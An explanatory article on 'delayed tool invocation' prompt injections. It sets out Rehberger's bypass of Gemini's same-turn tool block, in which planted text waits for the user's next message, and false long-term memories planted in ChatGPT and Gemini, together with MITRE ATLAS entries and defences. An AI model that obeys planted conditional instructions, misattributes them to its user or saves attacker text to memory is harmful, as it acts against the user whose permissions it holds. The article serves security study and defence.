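# Delayed tool invocation: prompt injections that wait for the user's next message

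## How an assistant reads untrusted text and calls tools

Delayed tool invocation is an attack on AI assistants that can read a person's mail or documents and act on that person's behalf. The attacker plants an instruction in text that the assistant will later read, worded so that the assistant acts on it only after the user sends another message, usually an ordinary one. The attack is a type of indirect prompt injection, which security researchers have studied since 2023. It depends on how developers connect language models to other software and on what text a model receives from one message to the next.

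Suppose an assistant can summarise its user's mail, search the user's files, and switch a lamp on or off.

### How a language model operates a lamp

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. By itself it can't fetch an email or switch anything on. To give it tools, developers supply a written list of operations, each with a name, a description and a set of arguments, and write ordinary software that picks out requests in an agreed format from the model's output. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of its Claude documentation, describes this arrangement as a contract in which the model "never runs anything on its own".

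Say the user asks for a summary of today's mail. Roughly this happens:

1. The application sends the model the user's message, together with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the list of tools.
2. The model outputs a structured request: the name of the mail tool, and today's date as its argument.
3. The application reads the request, opens the mailbox with the user's credentials and fetches the messages.
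4. The application sends the model a new and longer text, which holds everything from step 1 plus the request and the fetched mail.
5. The model outputs either a summary for the user or another tool request, in which case the application goes back to step 3.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same five steps for the company's models. It adds that OpenAI's software inserts the tool definitions into the system message. The tool list, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as text.

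The loop can repeat many times before the user sees anything. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, so one request from the developer's application may trigger several searches before an answer comes back. A turn, meaning one user message and everything the assistant does in response, can therefore contain a dozen tool calls even if the user typed a single sentence.

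The model's request has no effect until step 3, and the application can ignore it. The application's code therefore determines whether the lamp comes on. OpenAI also lets developers restrict which tools the model may call on a particular request, or turn them all off.

### What carries over from one turn to the next

The model keeps no memory of a chat between requests, so the application resends the transcript each time with the new message at the end. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". The context is all the text that the model receives at a given moment. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the input at each turn contains all previous history plus the current user message. The model's answer then becomes part of the next turn's input.

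In the mail example, the user reads the summary and then asks the assistant to switch on the lamp. The context for this second turn holds the system prompt, the tool list, the first request, the model's call to the mail tool, the full text of every email it fetched, the summary, and the new request. The emails are still in the context after the user has moved on to another task, and they also influenced the summary.

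This is usually but not always the case. Contexts have a maximum size (up to a million tokens on Anthropic's recent models), and applications have several ways of staying below it. A chat interface can drop the oldest material first. A developer can clear old tool results, which would remove the emails but leave the assistant's reply about them. The software can also replace the earlier conversation with a summary, which Anthropic and OpenAI both call compaction, and it is hard to predict which sentences of an email the summary would keep. None of this is likely to matter in a short chat about a morning's mail, which uses far fewer than a million tokens.

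Old text can also remain available after a session ends. OpenAI lets developers store a conversation's messages, tool calls and tool outputs and resume the conversation in another session or on another device.

### Instructions inside the reading matter

Some of the text in the context comes from strangers. Anyone can send an email or put up a web page, and many services let outsiders add calendar entries. Text that someone other than the user or the developer may have written is untrusted data, and it becomes a problem when it contains something that reads like an instruction.

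Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context. At first, most people pictured the attacker as a user trying to get around a chatbot's rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker who isn't present can leave instructions where the assistant will retrieve them, or email them to the victim. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat, which then ran on GPT-4. One scenario they listed was a personal assistant that reads an email containing instructions, looks up private data and emails it out.

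In the lamp example, an attacker sends an email that contains an instruction to switch on the lamp. When the user asks for a summary of the email, the model may summarise the instruction, as the user wanted, or it may output a request to the lamp tool. An injection meant to trigger the action at once is called an immediate injection.

This failure can happen without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated a mail client using Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model. Their system prompt told the model never to answer requests found inside emails and asked only for a summary. One email came from a colleague who was planning a team event and asked for a reply confirming receipt. The model called the function that sends email, even though the colleague had meant the request for the human reader.

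Zverev and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the problem. They took a task, a piece of data to perform it on, and a short extra question with a telltale answer. (One question asked for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" turned up in an analysis of a product launch, the model had answered the question instead of analysing it.) They ran each case twice, once with the question among the instructions and once with it inside the data. The separation score of a model $g$ is

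$$\widehat{\text{sep}}(g) = \frac{\text{cases answered as an instruction but not as data}}{\text{cases answered as an instruction}}$$

A perfect model would score 1, because it would always answer the question in the first position and never in the second. A model that treated both positions the same would score about 0. Across 9,160 cases, none of the tested models achieved high separation. The standard remedies, better prompts and further training, either helped little or made the models less useful. The scores are dated because the models were from 2024, and the test covered only single exchanges. The measure is still a good description of what developers want and don't reliably have.

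Developers already use special markers to separate the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own output and tool results, such as emails. Companies train their models to treat tool results as information only. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether four open models represent text according to these markers. They first wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool-result markers. If the markers determined how a model represents text, the classifier should have identified nearly all of these messages as tool results. Instead, the models still represented text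 that sounded like a user's as the user's. The classifier gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and "tool" at most 20 percent.

The models in that experiment had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may do better. But the result is what one would expect from the way language models are designed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and careless websites ran them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database can never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, and any distinction it makes between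 instructions and data comes from training. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as programmers fixed SQL injection.

### Acting with someone else's permissions

An email that can distort an assistant's summary is a security problem, not just a nuisance, when the software that executes the model's requests uses the user's permissions. Those permissions give the assistant access to the user's files and lamp, which the stranger who wrote the email doesn't have.

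Computer scientists call this the confused deputy, after an incident long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and a user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the bills. The user could not have written to that file directly. According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from both the user and the company, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write.

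His remedy was to combine the reference to a file and the permission to write to it in a single object, called a capability, which whoever wants the output must supply. This works for a compiler because a programmer can identify which line of code writes debugging output and which writes statistics. It is harder with an assistant, because the model produces each tool request from the entire context, where the user's words and the stranger's are mixed together, and no line of code is tied to one party's request. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

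An exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista produced a simple rule: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email could then not control the user's lamp, because the stranger can't. The rule's simplicity is attractive, but the rule is restrictive, because a user may well want to get a summary and control the lamp in the same conversation.

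Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The example assistant has the first two. It can't send mail, but Willison also counts loading an image from a web address or showing a link for the user to click, since either can carry stolen text out. He notes that vendors who fix such reports usually block the way out and leave the injection itself alone. That is a sensible defence against theft, but it doesn't stop an injection from controlling the lamp. An attacker who wants an action rather than information needs only untrusted text and a tool that changes something. The wider category to worry about is therefore sensitive tools, meaning those that read private data, change something or send something out.

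### Three places for a guardrail

A developer can defend against prompt injection by intervening on the incoming text, inside the model, or on the outgoing tool call. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 41 papers on defences in much this way. The boundaries between these categories are a matter of judgement, and *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, groups some kinds of training with restrictions on tool calls. But a guardrail's position determines what information it can use.

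A filter, usually a small classifier or a second language model, checks the email for passages resembling an injection before the model reads it. This takes little compute, but it happens before there is a tool call to inspect. *ToolFence* (2026) notes that a content classifier cannot verify that the user authorised the recipient or web address in a later call. The filter also has to classify sentences without their context. "Could you leave the lamp on tonight?" may be an ordinary message to a flatmate or an instruction meant for the assistant. Since attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways, Willison is suspicious of products that advertise catching 95 percent of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security.

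Defences inside the model have the most information to work with, because the whole context is available there: what the user asked, what the email contained, and which tools exist. Companies train models to rank the user's words above text from tools, and some researchers monitor the model's internal activations for signs that it is following the wrong text. The weakness of training is that the model still judges which text to follow using the same mechanism the attacker is trying to confuse. *ToolFence* adds two practical objections: training requires access to the model's weights, which a developer renting a commercial model doesn't have, and even a well-trained model gives no external guarantee about any particular tool call.

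The third place is the application's own code, between the model's request for a tool call and its execution. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark with its own defence, has a gate of this kind. Its input includes the tool's name and arguments, the findings of an earlier text filter and a record of the session so far. Fixed rules then allow the call, block it, or hold it until a human approves. The wording of an email cannot change these rules, which is why David C wants designers to put more effort here than into keeping bad text out. However, the gate acts only after the model has read everything, and it covers only tool calls, so it cannot stop an email from leading the model to write a false summary.

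Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some execution-level defences cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended assistant, or refused so early that the assistant became useless for complicated tasks. Text filters were faster but offered no firm protection against more sophisticated injections.

A request to switch on the lamp names the same tool, argument and account whether the user or the email prompted it, so the gate's code needs a record of what the assistant had been reading to tell the two cases apart. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, a 2024 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a defence against this confused-deputy problem in Google's assistant. A developer can keep a label outside the model on everything that untrusted data has influenced, or can record only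 whether the assistant has fetched outside text since the user last typed. Rehberger found roughly the simpler check in Gemini.

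## Gemini's same-turn block and the first bypass, 2023–2024

By September 2023, add-ons called Extensions let Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini, search for flights and hotels, use YouTube, and read the user's Gmail, Drive and Docs. Embrace the Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes Rehberger's first tests of Extensions. He asked Bard to summarize some of his older YouTube videos and then a Google Doc, and Bard followed the instructions he had planted. The Google Doc worried him more because an attacker can share one with someone without their consent.

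Rehberger's first full attack sent out text from the conversation. Bard could show images in its answers, and a browser automatically fetches each image from the web address in the answer. Instructions in a shared document made Bard put words from the chat into such an address, and a script that Rehberger controlled recorded them. Google allowed images only from its own domains, but it also let anyone host small scripts on one of those domains, so the restriction didn't stop the attack. Rehberger reported the problem on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed on 19 October that it was fixed. Willison, in *Hacking Google Bard*, called this the first reported prompt injection attack against Bard's new access to personal documents.

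That attack could leak only what was already in the chat. To get the rest of someone's mail and files, an attacker would need an injection that made Bard call an Extension to fetch them.

### Which Extensions an injection could start

Rehberger tried this in November 2023. Bard had recently become able to analyse images, and Embrace the Red's *Image to Prompt Injection with Google Bard* had shown that it would follow instructions written inside one. An injection in an image could also start Extensions. In one test, Bard called four of them in a single turn, including Flights and Hotels. YouTube also worked, but the Workspace Extension, which reaches the user's mail and documents, didn't run.

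Rehberger concluded that Google had built a guardrail around the tools that touch private data. Once untrusted data had entered the context, Bard would refuse to call those tools for the rest of the turn. To write the rule down, let $u(t) = 1$ if the assistant has fetched untrusted data in turn $t$, and $u(t) = 0$ if it hasn't. Let $S$ be the set of sensitive tools. When the model requests a tool $c$ in turn $t$, the guardrail's decision is

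$$\text{decision}(c, t) = \begin{cases} \text{block} & \text{if } c \in S \text{ and } u(t) = 1 \\ \text{allow} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Flights and Hotels are outside $S$, so they ran. Workspace is inside it, so it didn't. This is the same-turn block.

Reading an email is itself a Workspace call, so if Gemini refused every Workspace call in any turn that involved an email, it could never summarise one. $u(t)$ therefore presumably starts each turn at 0 and changes to 1 when the outside text arrives. The guardrail would then allow the first read and block any sensitive call that the email's text prompts.

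Rehberger could not see Google's code, which may have been more complicated than this. His first observation would also fit a stricter guardrail that blocked Workspace for as long as any untrusted text remained in the context. The two guardrails behave identically within a single turn but differ when the user sends another message.

He liked the idea, whichever version Google had chosen. According to Embrace The Red, Google seemed to have anticipated the threat, and other vendors had not yet adopted anything similar. An injection that acted in the same turn could still make Bard look up hotels, which is a nuisance, but it couldn't make Bard open the user's email.

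### The test in two turns

For the test Rehberger put a document about cats in a Google Drive and sent an email with planted text in it. The planted text had four parts:

- a claim that everything above it was only introduction, and that the real content was a sentence for Gemini to print;
- a condition, namely that the user makes a new request;
- the tool to use when that happens, the Workspace Extension;
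- the task for the tool, which was to find the cat document and print it in full.

The first part targeted the summary. If it worked, Gemini would repeat the other three parts in its answer. The text contained no instruction to call a tool in the current turn, so the guardrail had nothing to block.

The table shows both turns of the test. The values of $u$ and the guardrail's decisions are based on the rule Rehberger inferred, since he could see only Gemini's inputs and outputs.

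| Step | $u$ | What the context holds | Guardrail's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1: the user asks about the email | 0 | Standing instructions, tool list, the user's request | No call yet |
| Turn 1: Gemini requests the email | 0 | The same | Allow |
| Turn 1: the email arrives | 1 | The above, plus the email and its planted condition | Would block any further Workspace call, but none comes |
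| Turn 1: Gemini answers | 1 | The above, plus an answer that repeats the condition | No call to check |
| Turn 2: the user makes another request | 0 | Everything from turn 1, plus the new message | No call yet |
| Turn 2: Gemini requests the cat document | 0 | The same | Allow |
| Turn 2: the document arrives | 0, or 1 if Gemini counts the user's own files as untrusted | The above, plus the text of the document | Too late to matter |

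Rehberger's video shows Gemini calling the Workspace Extension by itself in the second turn and bringing the document's text into the chat. This rules out the stricter guardrail, which would have checked the whole context and blocked the call because the email was still in it.

### Two errors that combine

The guardrail makes the first error. What puts the user at risk is the presence of an attacker's text in the context, and $u(t)$ measures something slightly different, namely whether such text arrived during the current turn. Write $x(t) = 1$ if there is untrusted text anywhere in the context in turn $t$. In turn 1 of the test, once the email has arrived, $u$ and $x$ are both 1, and the guardrail gives the right answer. In turn 2, $u$ has gone back to 0 and $x$ is still 1. Nothing about the email has changed in between. The software has simply stopped counting it. (A rule that didn't reset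 would have caught the second call, along with plenty of calls that users really wanted.)

Deleting the email from the context at the end of the turn wouldn't have been enough to stop this attack, because the planted text made Gemini repeat the condition in its answer, which would have stayed in the transcript.

The second error is the model's. In a later Embrace the Red post, *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger explains that when the trigger arrives, Gemini handles the planted action as if the user had directly asked for it. This may happen because the context ends with a real message from the user, right after the assistant's own statement that such a message is the cue for a particular tool call. Someone who read the transcript without knowing where that statement came from might think the user and the assistant had agreed on it.

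This is an interpretation, as Rehberger could not look inside Gemini. The experiments by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell on other models make it more plausible, since those models represented text as the user's when it merely sounded like a user. But a model might also carry out a conditional instruction just because it is there, without attributing it to anybody. The guardrail receives the same request in either case, but a company trying to train the behaviour away would need to know the cause, because a model that misidentifies who is speaking needs different training from one that obeys any instruction it finds.

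The attack needs both errors. If the model had treated the planted condition only as email text to summarise, no unwanted request would have reached the guardrail in turn 2, and resetting $u$ would have done no harm. The guardrail would still have blocked the request if $u$ had stayed at 1, no matter how the model interpreted the condition.

### Why a real user is the perfect trigger

In effect, the same-turn block lets Gemini use sensitive tools only when the latest text it received came from the user, not from an email or a web page.

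In turn 2, the last message does come from the account's owner, who typed the request by hand in their own session. Any check that the message is genuine will pass, so better authentication wouldn't help.

The same-turn block doesn't check whether the user's message asked for the tool call. Rehberger had set out to learn whether Gemini would use the Workspace Extension "without the user explicitly and knowingly authorizing the action", and the block treats the arrival of a new message as that authorisation. This often works, because someone who types "find my document about cats" has authorised a search for the document. A follow-up question about the email doesn't authorise such a search, yet the guardrail can receive an identical request in both cases, with $u = 0$.

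Rehberger's posts don't give Google's reasons for letting the rule reset, but convenience is a likely one. People sometimes read an email and then ask for a related file, and an assistant that refused to open any document for the rest of the chat would be irritating.

Rehberger's condition was also very easy to meet. His email tied the action to any new request, so anyone who kept chatting would trigger it. If an attacker ties the action to a particular word instead, the user has to happen to say it. The user's best protection was to notice the odd sentence in the summary and stop chatting. Rehberger allows that a victim might or might not notice it.

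### How much the demonstration proves

Rehberger showed that the bypass was possible in one product, with one email and one document. He did not report how many attempts he made, so the success rate is unknown. A language model can respond differently to the same text each time, so a video of one success does not show whether the attack works nearly always or one time in twenty. His image attack on Bard a couple of months earlier is a reason for some caution, because he reported that it took him ten tries to get the planted text right and that Bard, unlike other chatbots, needed worked examples before it would build the web address properly. But attackers can practice on their own accounts, so the ten tries reflect the effort of preparing an attack more than a victim's chances.

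The harm was also small, because the document's text appeared in its owner's chat and the attacker received nothing. To steal the text, an attacker would have needed a way to send it out, and Google had closed the known one, the image route, in October 2023. The image attack could send out whatever was in the chat but couldn't add private files to it. Combined with the delayed call, which could add them, it could have sent those files to an attacker.

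For this reason Embrace The Red rated the impact as limited at the time, but high if anyone found a new way to get data out or if Google released an Extension that could write as well as read. Both were plausible. The list of permitted domains hadn't changed and images still displayed, so Rehberger guessed that Google had fixed the image route by adding a filter to keep chat data out of image addresses. The limited impact of the delayed call therefore depended partly on a fix he didn't fully understand. Gemini later gained the ability to write to long-term memory, and Rehberger used the same delay to put false entries in it.

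### Google's response

Rehberger reported the bypass to Google in November 2023, and Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue. When he published his findings in 2024, he still didn't know what the company planned to do about it.

The image attack, by contrast, had a confirmed fix a month after it was reported. The delayed call was probably harder to fix because a filter on image addresses takes little away from users, whereas almost any repair to the same-turn block changes what the assistant will do after reading someone's mail. It was also less urgent, because nobody had shown how to get the data out. The technique still worked in December 2024, when Rehberger reported the attack on Gemini's memory, which depended on the same delay. Google had by then known about the technique for more than a year. It later added protections aimed at the technique, which the security company SafeBreach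 (2026) describes as recent.

### The entries in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS has entries for techniques, which are the individual moves an attacker can make, and for case studies, which break real events down into those moves.

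MITRE added Rehberger's test as case study AML.CS0038 on 7 November 2025. It dates the case to February 2024, about three months after he did the work, and classes it as an exercise, its label for researchers' demonstrations, rather than an incident. The entry's only reference is Rehberger's own post, so it isn't independent confirmation that the attack worked.

The record has six steps:

| Step | What happened | ATLAS technique | Attacker's aim |
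|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rehberger wrote the planted text | AML.T0065 | Resource development |
| 2 | He put it in the body of a long email | AML.T0093 | Initial access |
| 3 | The user asked Gemini about the email, and Gemini followed the text | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection | Execution |
| 4 | The text put off the tool call until the next interaction | AML.T0094, delayed execution | Defence evasion |
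| 5 | The user wrote again, and Gemini called the Workspace Extension | AML.T0053 | Privilege escalation |
| 6 | The document's text entered the chat | AML.T0085.001 | Collection |

The sequence ends at collection. ATLAS has a separate category, exfiltration, for getting data out of the victim's system, and several other case studies include it. In AML.CS0037, for instance, researchers got a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio to email them customer records. Rehberger's case has no such step, which matches his own estimate of the harm.

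Two ATLAS techniques could describe a delayed injection, and they are easy to confuse. AML.T0051.002, "Triggered", covers a prompt injection set off by a user action or an event in the victim's environment. Read literally, that includes Rehberger's attack, since the user's second message is a user action. But the technique is mostly concerned with agents that start work without anyone asking, for example when an email lands in an inbox they monitor. MITRE uses it for the Copilot Studio case, where the arrival of the researchers' email was enough to start the agent. That event causes the model to read the planted text, whereas in Rehberger's attack the model has already read the text and the user's message causes it to act.

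AML.T0094, "Delay Execution of LLM Instructions", is the closer match, and MITRE assigns it to the fourth step of Rehberger's case. It covers instructions that an AI system should follow only in response to a future event, such as a keyword or the next interaction, so that they escape detection or get past a control. MITRE created both entries on 4 November 2025 and rates the maturity of both as "Demonstrated", which is lower than the "Realized" rating for prompt injection in general.

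The definition of AML.T0094 slightly misdescribes the guardrail that the delay defeats. It refers to controls that block certain tools "during a conversation turn that has untrusted data in context". Read literally, that is the stricter guardrail, which checks $x(t)$ and would have stopped Rehberger's attack, because the email is still in context in turn 2. The case study more accurately describes the control as applying in the turn in which untrusted data enters the context.

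MITRE also runs D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences that links attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects an attack touches, such as files and messages. The D3FEND page for this technique, which MITRE calls *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions*, repeats the ATLAS definition. It contains a call for contributions because it lists no digital objects for the technique, and therefore no countermeasures.

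## False entries in an assistant's long-term memory, 2024–2025

In Rehberger's first test, Gemini fetched a private document and displayed it to its owner, which gave the attacker nothing. A delayed call is more useful to an attacker if the tool saves information. By late 2024, both ChatGPT and Gemini had a tool that stored facts about the user for later conversations.

### How a note gets into later conversations

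Developers build long-term memory from a tool and some stored text. Rehberger worked out ChatGPT's version by getting it to reveal its system prompt, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a 2024 post on the memory feature. It works like this:

1. The user mentions something worth keeping, such as a liking for cookies.
2. The model calls a memory tool with a short note as the argument.
3. The application stores the note in the user's account and displays "Memory updated" above the answer.
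4. When the user opens a new conversation, the application adds the stored notes to the end of the system prompt.

Saving injected text to memory improves an attacker's position. The text might enter one conversation inside a tool result, but if the model saves it, it enters the next conversation alongside the developer's instructions.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024 and extended it to most users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024).

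### False memories in ChatGPT

Rehberger tried to plant memories in ChatGPT by three routes. Two of them, a Google Doc and an image, worked without a delay, apparently because ChatGPT had no protection there. Every bullet point in the document became a memory. He could also create dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones.

The third route, a web page, was harder because ChatGPT read the page but didn't call the memory tool. Rehberger first suspected that the application had a fixed rule disabling tools once outside text entered the conversation. He then got past the protection two or three times by tying the memory call to a request for an image, and a few times with a delayed instruction, though this was "flaky". A fixed rule would have blocked both methods however he worded the page. Even a same-turn block like Gemini's should have stopped the image method, which needed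 no second message from the user. He concluded that the protection probably relied on a model's judgement, either ChatGPT's own or that of a second model checking for instructions.

He reported the false memories in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

In June Rehberger sent OpenAI a more serious version, which he later published in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time the saved note was an instruction that made ChatGPT's Mac app load an invisible image from his server with each answer and put the conversation's text into the image's address. Because the app added the note to every new conversation, it kept sending him whatever the user typed and whatever ChatGPT replied, long after the user had left the malicious page. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024 by blocking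 the images. Like Google's fix for Bard, this stopped the data from getting out but didn't prevent the injection, so a website or document could still write memories.

### The Gemini demonstration

Google first offered Gemini's memory to paying subscribers, so Rehberger bought a month's subscription in autumn 2024 to test it. Gemini's protection for sensitive tools seemed to cover the memory tool too, but it isn't clear what kind of protection this was. Fudzilla describes it as training Gemini to resist memory changes the user hadn't approved, whereas the same-turn block that Rehberger inferred in 2023 would be a rule in the application. A delayed instruction could defeat the training by misleading the model, or the block by taking effect after the rule reset.

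Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein to Gemini and asked for a summary. At the top of the document, he had planted instructions for how the summary should end. The ending was to include an instruction for Gemini to save certain facts about the user if the user replied with one of three common words, followed by an offer to tell the user more about Einstein. The user would see both after an otherwise ordinary summary.

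When Rehberger accepted the offer, Gemini called the memory tool and saved, among other things, that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. He then asked Gemini his age to confirm that it was using the false entry. He reported the attack to Google in December 2024 and published it in February 2025.

The trigger was more specific than in the 2023 test, where Gemini waited for any new request. Here the attacker also wrote the question the user would answer, and so had a good idea of what the next message would say. One of the three trigger words was "no", so answering "no" to the offer would also have met the condition.

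To interpret the one-word reply "yes", Gemini had to look back at its own summary. The attacker had written both the summary's offer to say more about Einstein and its statement that "yes" meant saving some facts. Gemini had repeated a planted condition in 2023 too, but in this attack the document's only direct instruction was about the wording of the summary, and the instruction to save the facts took effect through the summary itself.

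A tool that could write data also changed what the attacker could achieve, as Rehberger had warned in 2024. The memory attack did not need a way to send data out, because it was complete once Gemini had saved the note. The false entry would remain in later conversations even if the user closed the current one and deleted the document.

As in 2023, Rehberger demonstrated the attack on his own account and gave no success rate. The planted condition also appeared in the summary, where the user could have read it, but Rehberger expects such sentences to become harder to spot as models produce longer answers.

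### Google's rating and Rehberger's reply

Google classed the attack as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact. According to its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a security vulnerability is a loophole that requires a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent in a useful feature. Google often leaves such a feature on and adds protections against large-scale exploitation.

Kowatek's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory* reprints a statement in which Google explained its rating to Ars Technica. Google considered the likelihood low because an attacker had to trick the user into summarising a malicious document and then into triggering the planted text. It considered the impact low because memory had a "limited impact on a user session". It also said the attack was not "a scalable, specific vector of abuse".

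Rehberger replied on Embrace the Red that the effect on an individual could still be significant, because false information in memory might influence that person's later conversations and decisions. His view doesn't quite contradict Google's, since the company was estimating harm across all its users and he was concerned about the one user an attacker targets.

Google's argument about likelihood is weaker than its argument about impact. People use the summary feature on documents that others have written, and the second trick was to get the user to answer a question. The argument about impact is stronger if one considers only what Rehberger demonstrated. The false memories he planted, a wrong age and a fondness for ice cream, were harmless, and he did not show Gemini saving an instruction to leak data, as ChatGPT had. But it is odd to judge impact by a single session when the feature is meant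 to affect later ones.

Google could also cite the notice that Gemini displays when it saves a memory, which links to the page where the user can delete the memory. Rehberger acknowledges that the notice is clear. It probably protects users better than the strange sentence in the summary, because people can learn to look for it. However, it appears only after Gemini has saved the memory, and a user who misses it has to find the memory later on that page.

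The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the attack as a hazard, meaning a plausible source of future harm, in *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory*. The monitor's AI-generated explanation is that researchers had only demonstrated the attack.

In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google later announced a separate reward programme for AI products, with one set of rewards for abuse and security problems. SecurityWeek lists persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment among the attacks the programme covers. A false memory seems to fit that description, but Google might not rate Rehberger's report any higher now.

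Rehberger advised users to regularly review what the assistant has saved and to be careful with documents from strangers. He advised developers to ask for explicit confirmation before saving a memory. He also recommended requiring confirmation for every sensitive tool once untrusted data has entered the conversation, which would remove the reset that the delay exploits. After the ChatGPT tests, he had suggested limiting how many memories an assistant can save at once.

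The advice to users is sensible, but it relies on the person under attack to defend themselves. Confirming each memory seems less of a burden, because the notes are short enough to read in full before approving. The confirmation would have to show the full text, since the user in the Gemini attack typed "yes" without knowing what it would do.

### Instructions that wait for another session

The Gemini attack needed one more message in the same chat. An instruction saved in memory can stay inactive much longer and can have its own trigger, such as the user mentioning an invoice. Two papers from 2025 use the term "logic-layer prompt control injection" for hidden conditional instructions, often encoded, that an attacker places in an assistant's memory or in a collection of documents the assistant searches.

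Atta, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *LPCI*, which has not been through peer review, report 1,700 test cases on five models and an overall success rate of 43 percent. Their results for each model were:

| Model | Test cases | Scored as "executed" | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 68 | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 | 400 | 196 | 49.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 400 | 195 | 48.8% |
| Claude | 400 | 126 | 31.5% |
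| ChatGPT | 405 | 61 | 15.1% |
| All five | 1,700 | 646 | 38.0% |

Of all cases, 38 percent succeeded. Averaging the five models' rates gives 43 percent, but this gives Gemini's 95 cases as much weight as the 400 or so for each of the others. Another version of the study, *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Atta, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), mentions rates of "up to 49%" in its abstract, but its results give 70.8 percent for Gemini, on 96 cases, and one of its charts gives an overall rate of 43 percent.

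The test procedure is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. A full attack of this kind would save an encoded instruction in one session, and the model would later retrieve it, decode it and act on it when the condition was met. The researchers' software instead decoded each instruction and sent it directly to the model in a single step. The researchers acknowledge that they did not simulate the chain of sessions, but argue that they tested the essential weakness, which is whether a model will carry out the malicious instruction once it arrives.

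That is reasonable to measure, but it is weak evidence about delay. A model might obey a command sent to it directly and ignore the same command in an old note, or the other way round. The software also scored replies by keyword, so "executed" means only that the reply looked compliant. A model can write such a reply without running anything. The 43 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often instructions in memory succeed.

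The evidence for the proposed defences is even weaker. One version reports that they block 84.94 percent of attacks, exactly the rate it reports for ChatGPT without them. The other reports that they cut the attack success rate to 5.3 percent, but gives no breakdown by model.

Atta, Bhatt and colleagues also describe a few separate demonstrations that are closer to the real attack. In one, on the chatbot service Poe, an instruction stored in an earlier session triggered an invoice approval. They describe it in a single sentence and don't say how many attempts they made.

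Fraunhofer IIS's *The Hidden Threat of Dormant Injections in Long-Term LLM Agents* reports preliminary experiments with assistants that do financial tasks. The planted instructions stayed in memory without setting off safeguards and reliably influenced decisions once their trigger condition was met. The post gives no figures. Rehberger's attack on the ChatGPT Mac app remains the best documented case of an injection that acts in later sessions, although its instruction applied to every conversation rather than waiting for a particular event.

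### What to record about each note

In the Fraunhofer experiments, the researchers often could not trace the instruction to its source. An assistant's developer would have the same difficulty with a memory store that holds only the text of each note. ChatGPT did show a date beside each memory, but it wasn't the date ChatGPT had saved the note, and Rehberger couldn't work out what it meant.

A missing origin also undermines any rule that treats a conversation as untrusted once outside text has entered it. At the start of a new conversation the assistant has fetched nothing, so the software would normally consider the context clean. But the context may already contain a note that came from a stranger's document. Let $\ell(m) = 1$ if the assistant saved note $m$ while its context contained untrusted data, or an answer based on such data, and $\ell(m) = 0$ otherwise. If $M$ is the set of notes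 that the application loads, the conversation should start with the label

$$x_{\text{start}} = \max_{m \in M} \ell(m)$$

A single labelled note is enough to make the whole conversation untrusted.

Both versions of the logic-layer study propose that each memory record its time, its author (the system, the user or a particular tool) and a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, which changes if the text changes. Each entry would also include the previous entry's hash, so that nobody could change an old memory without being detected.

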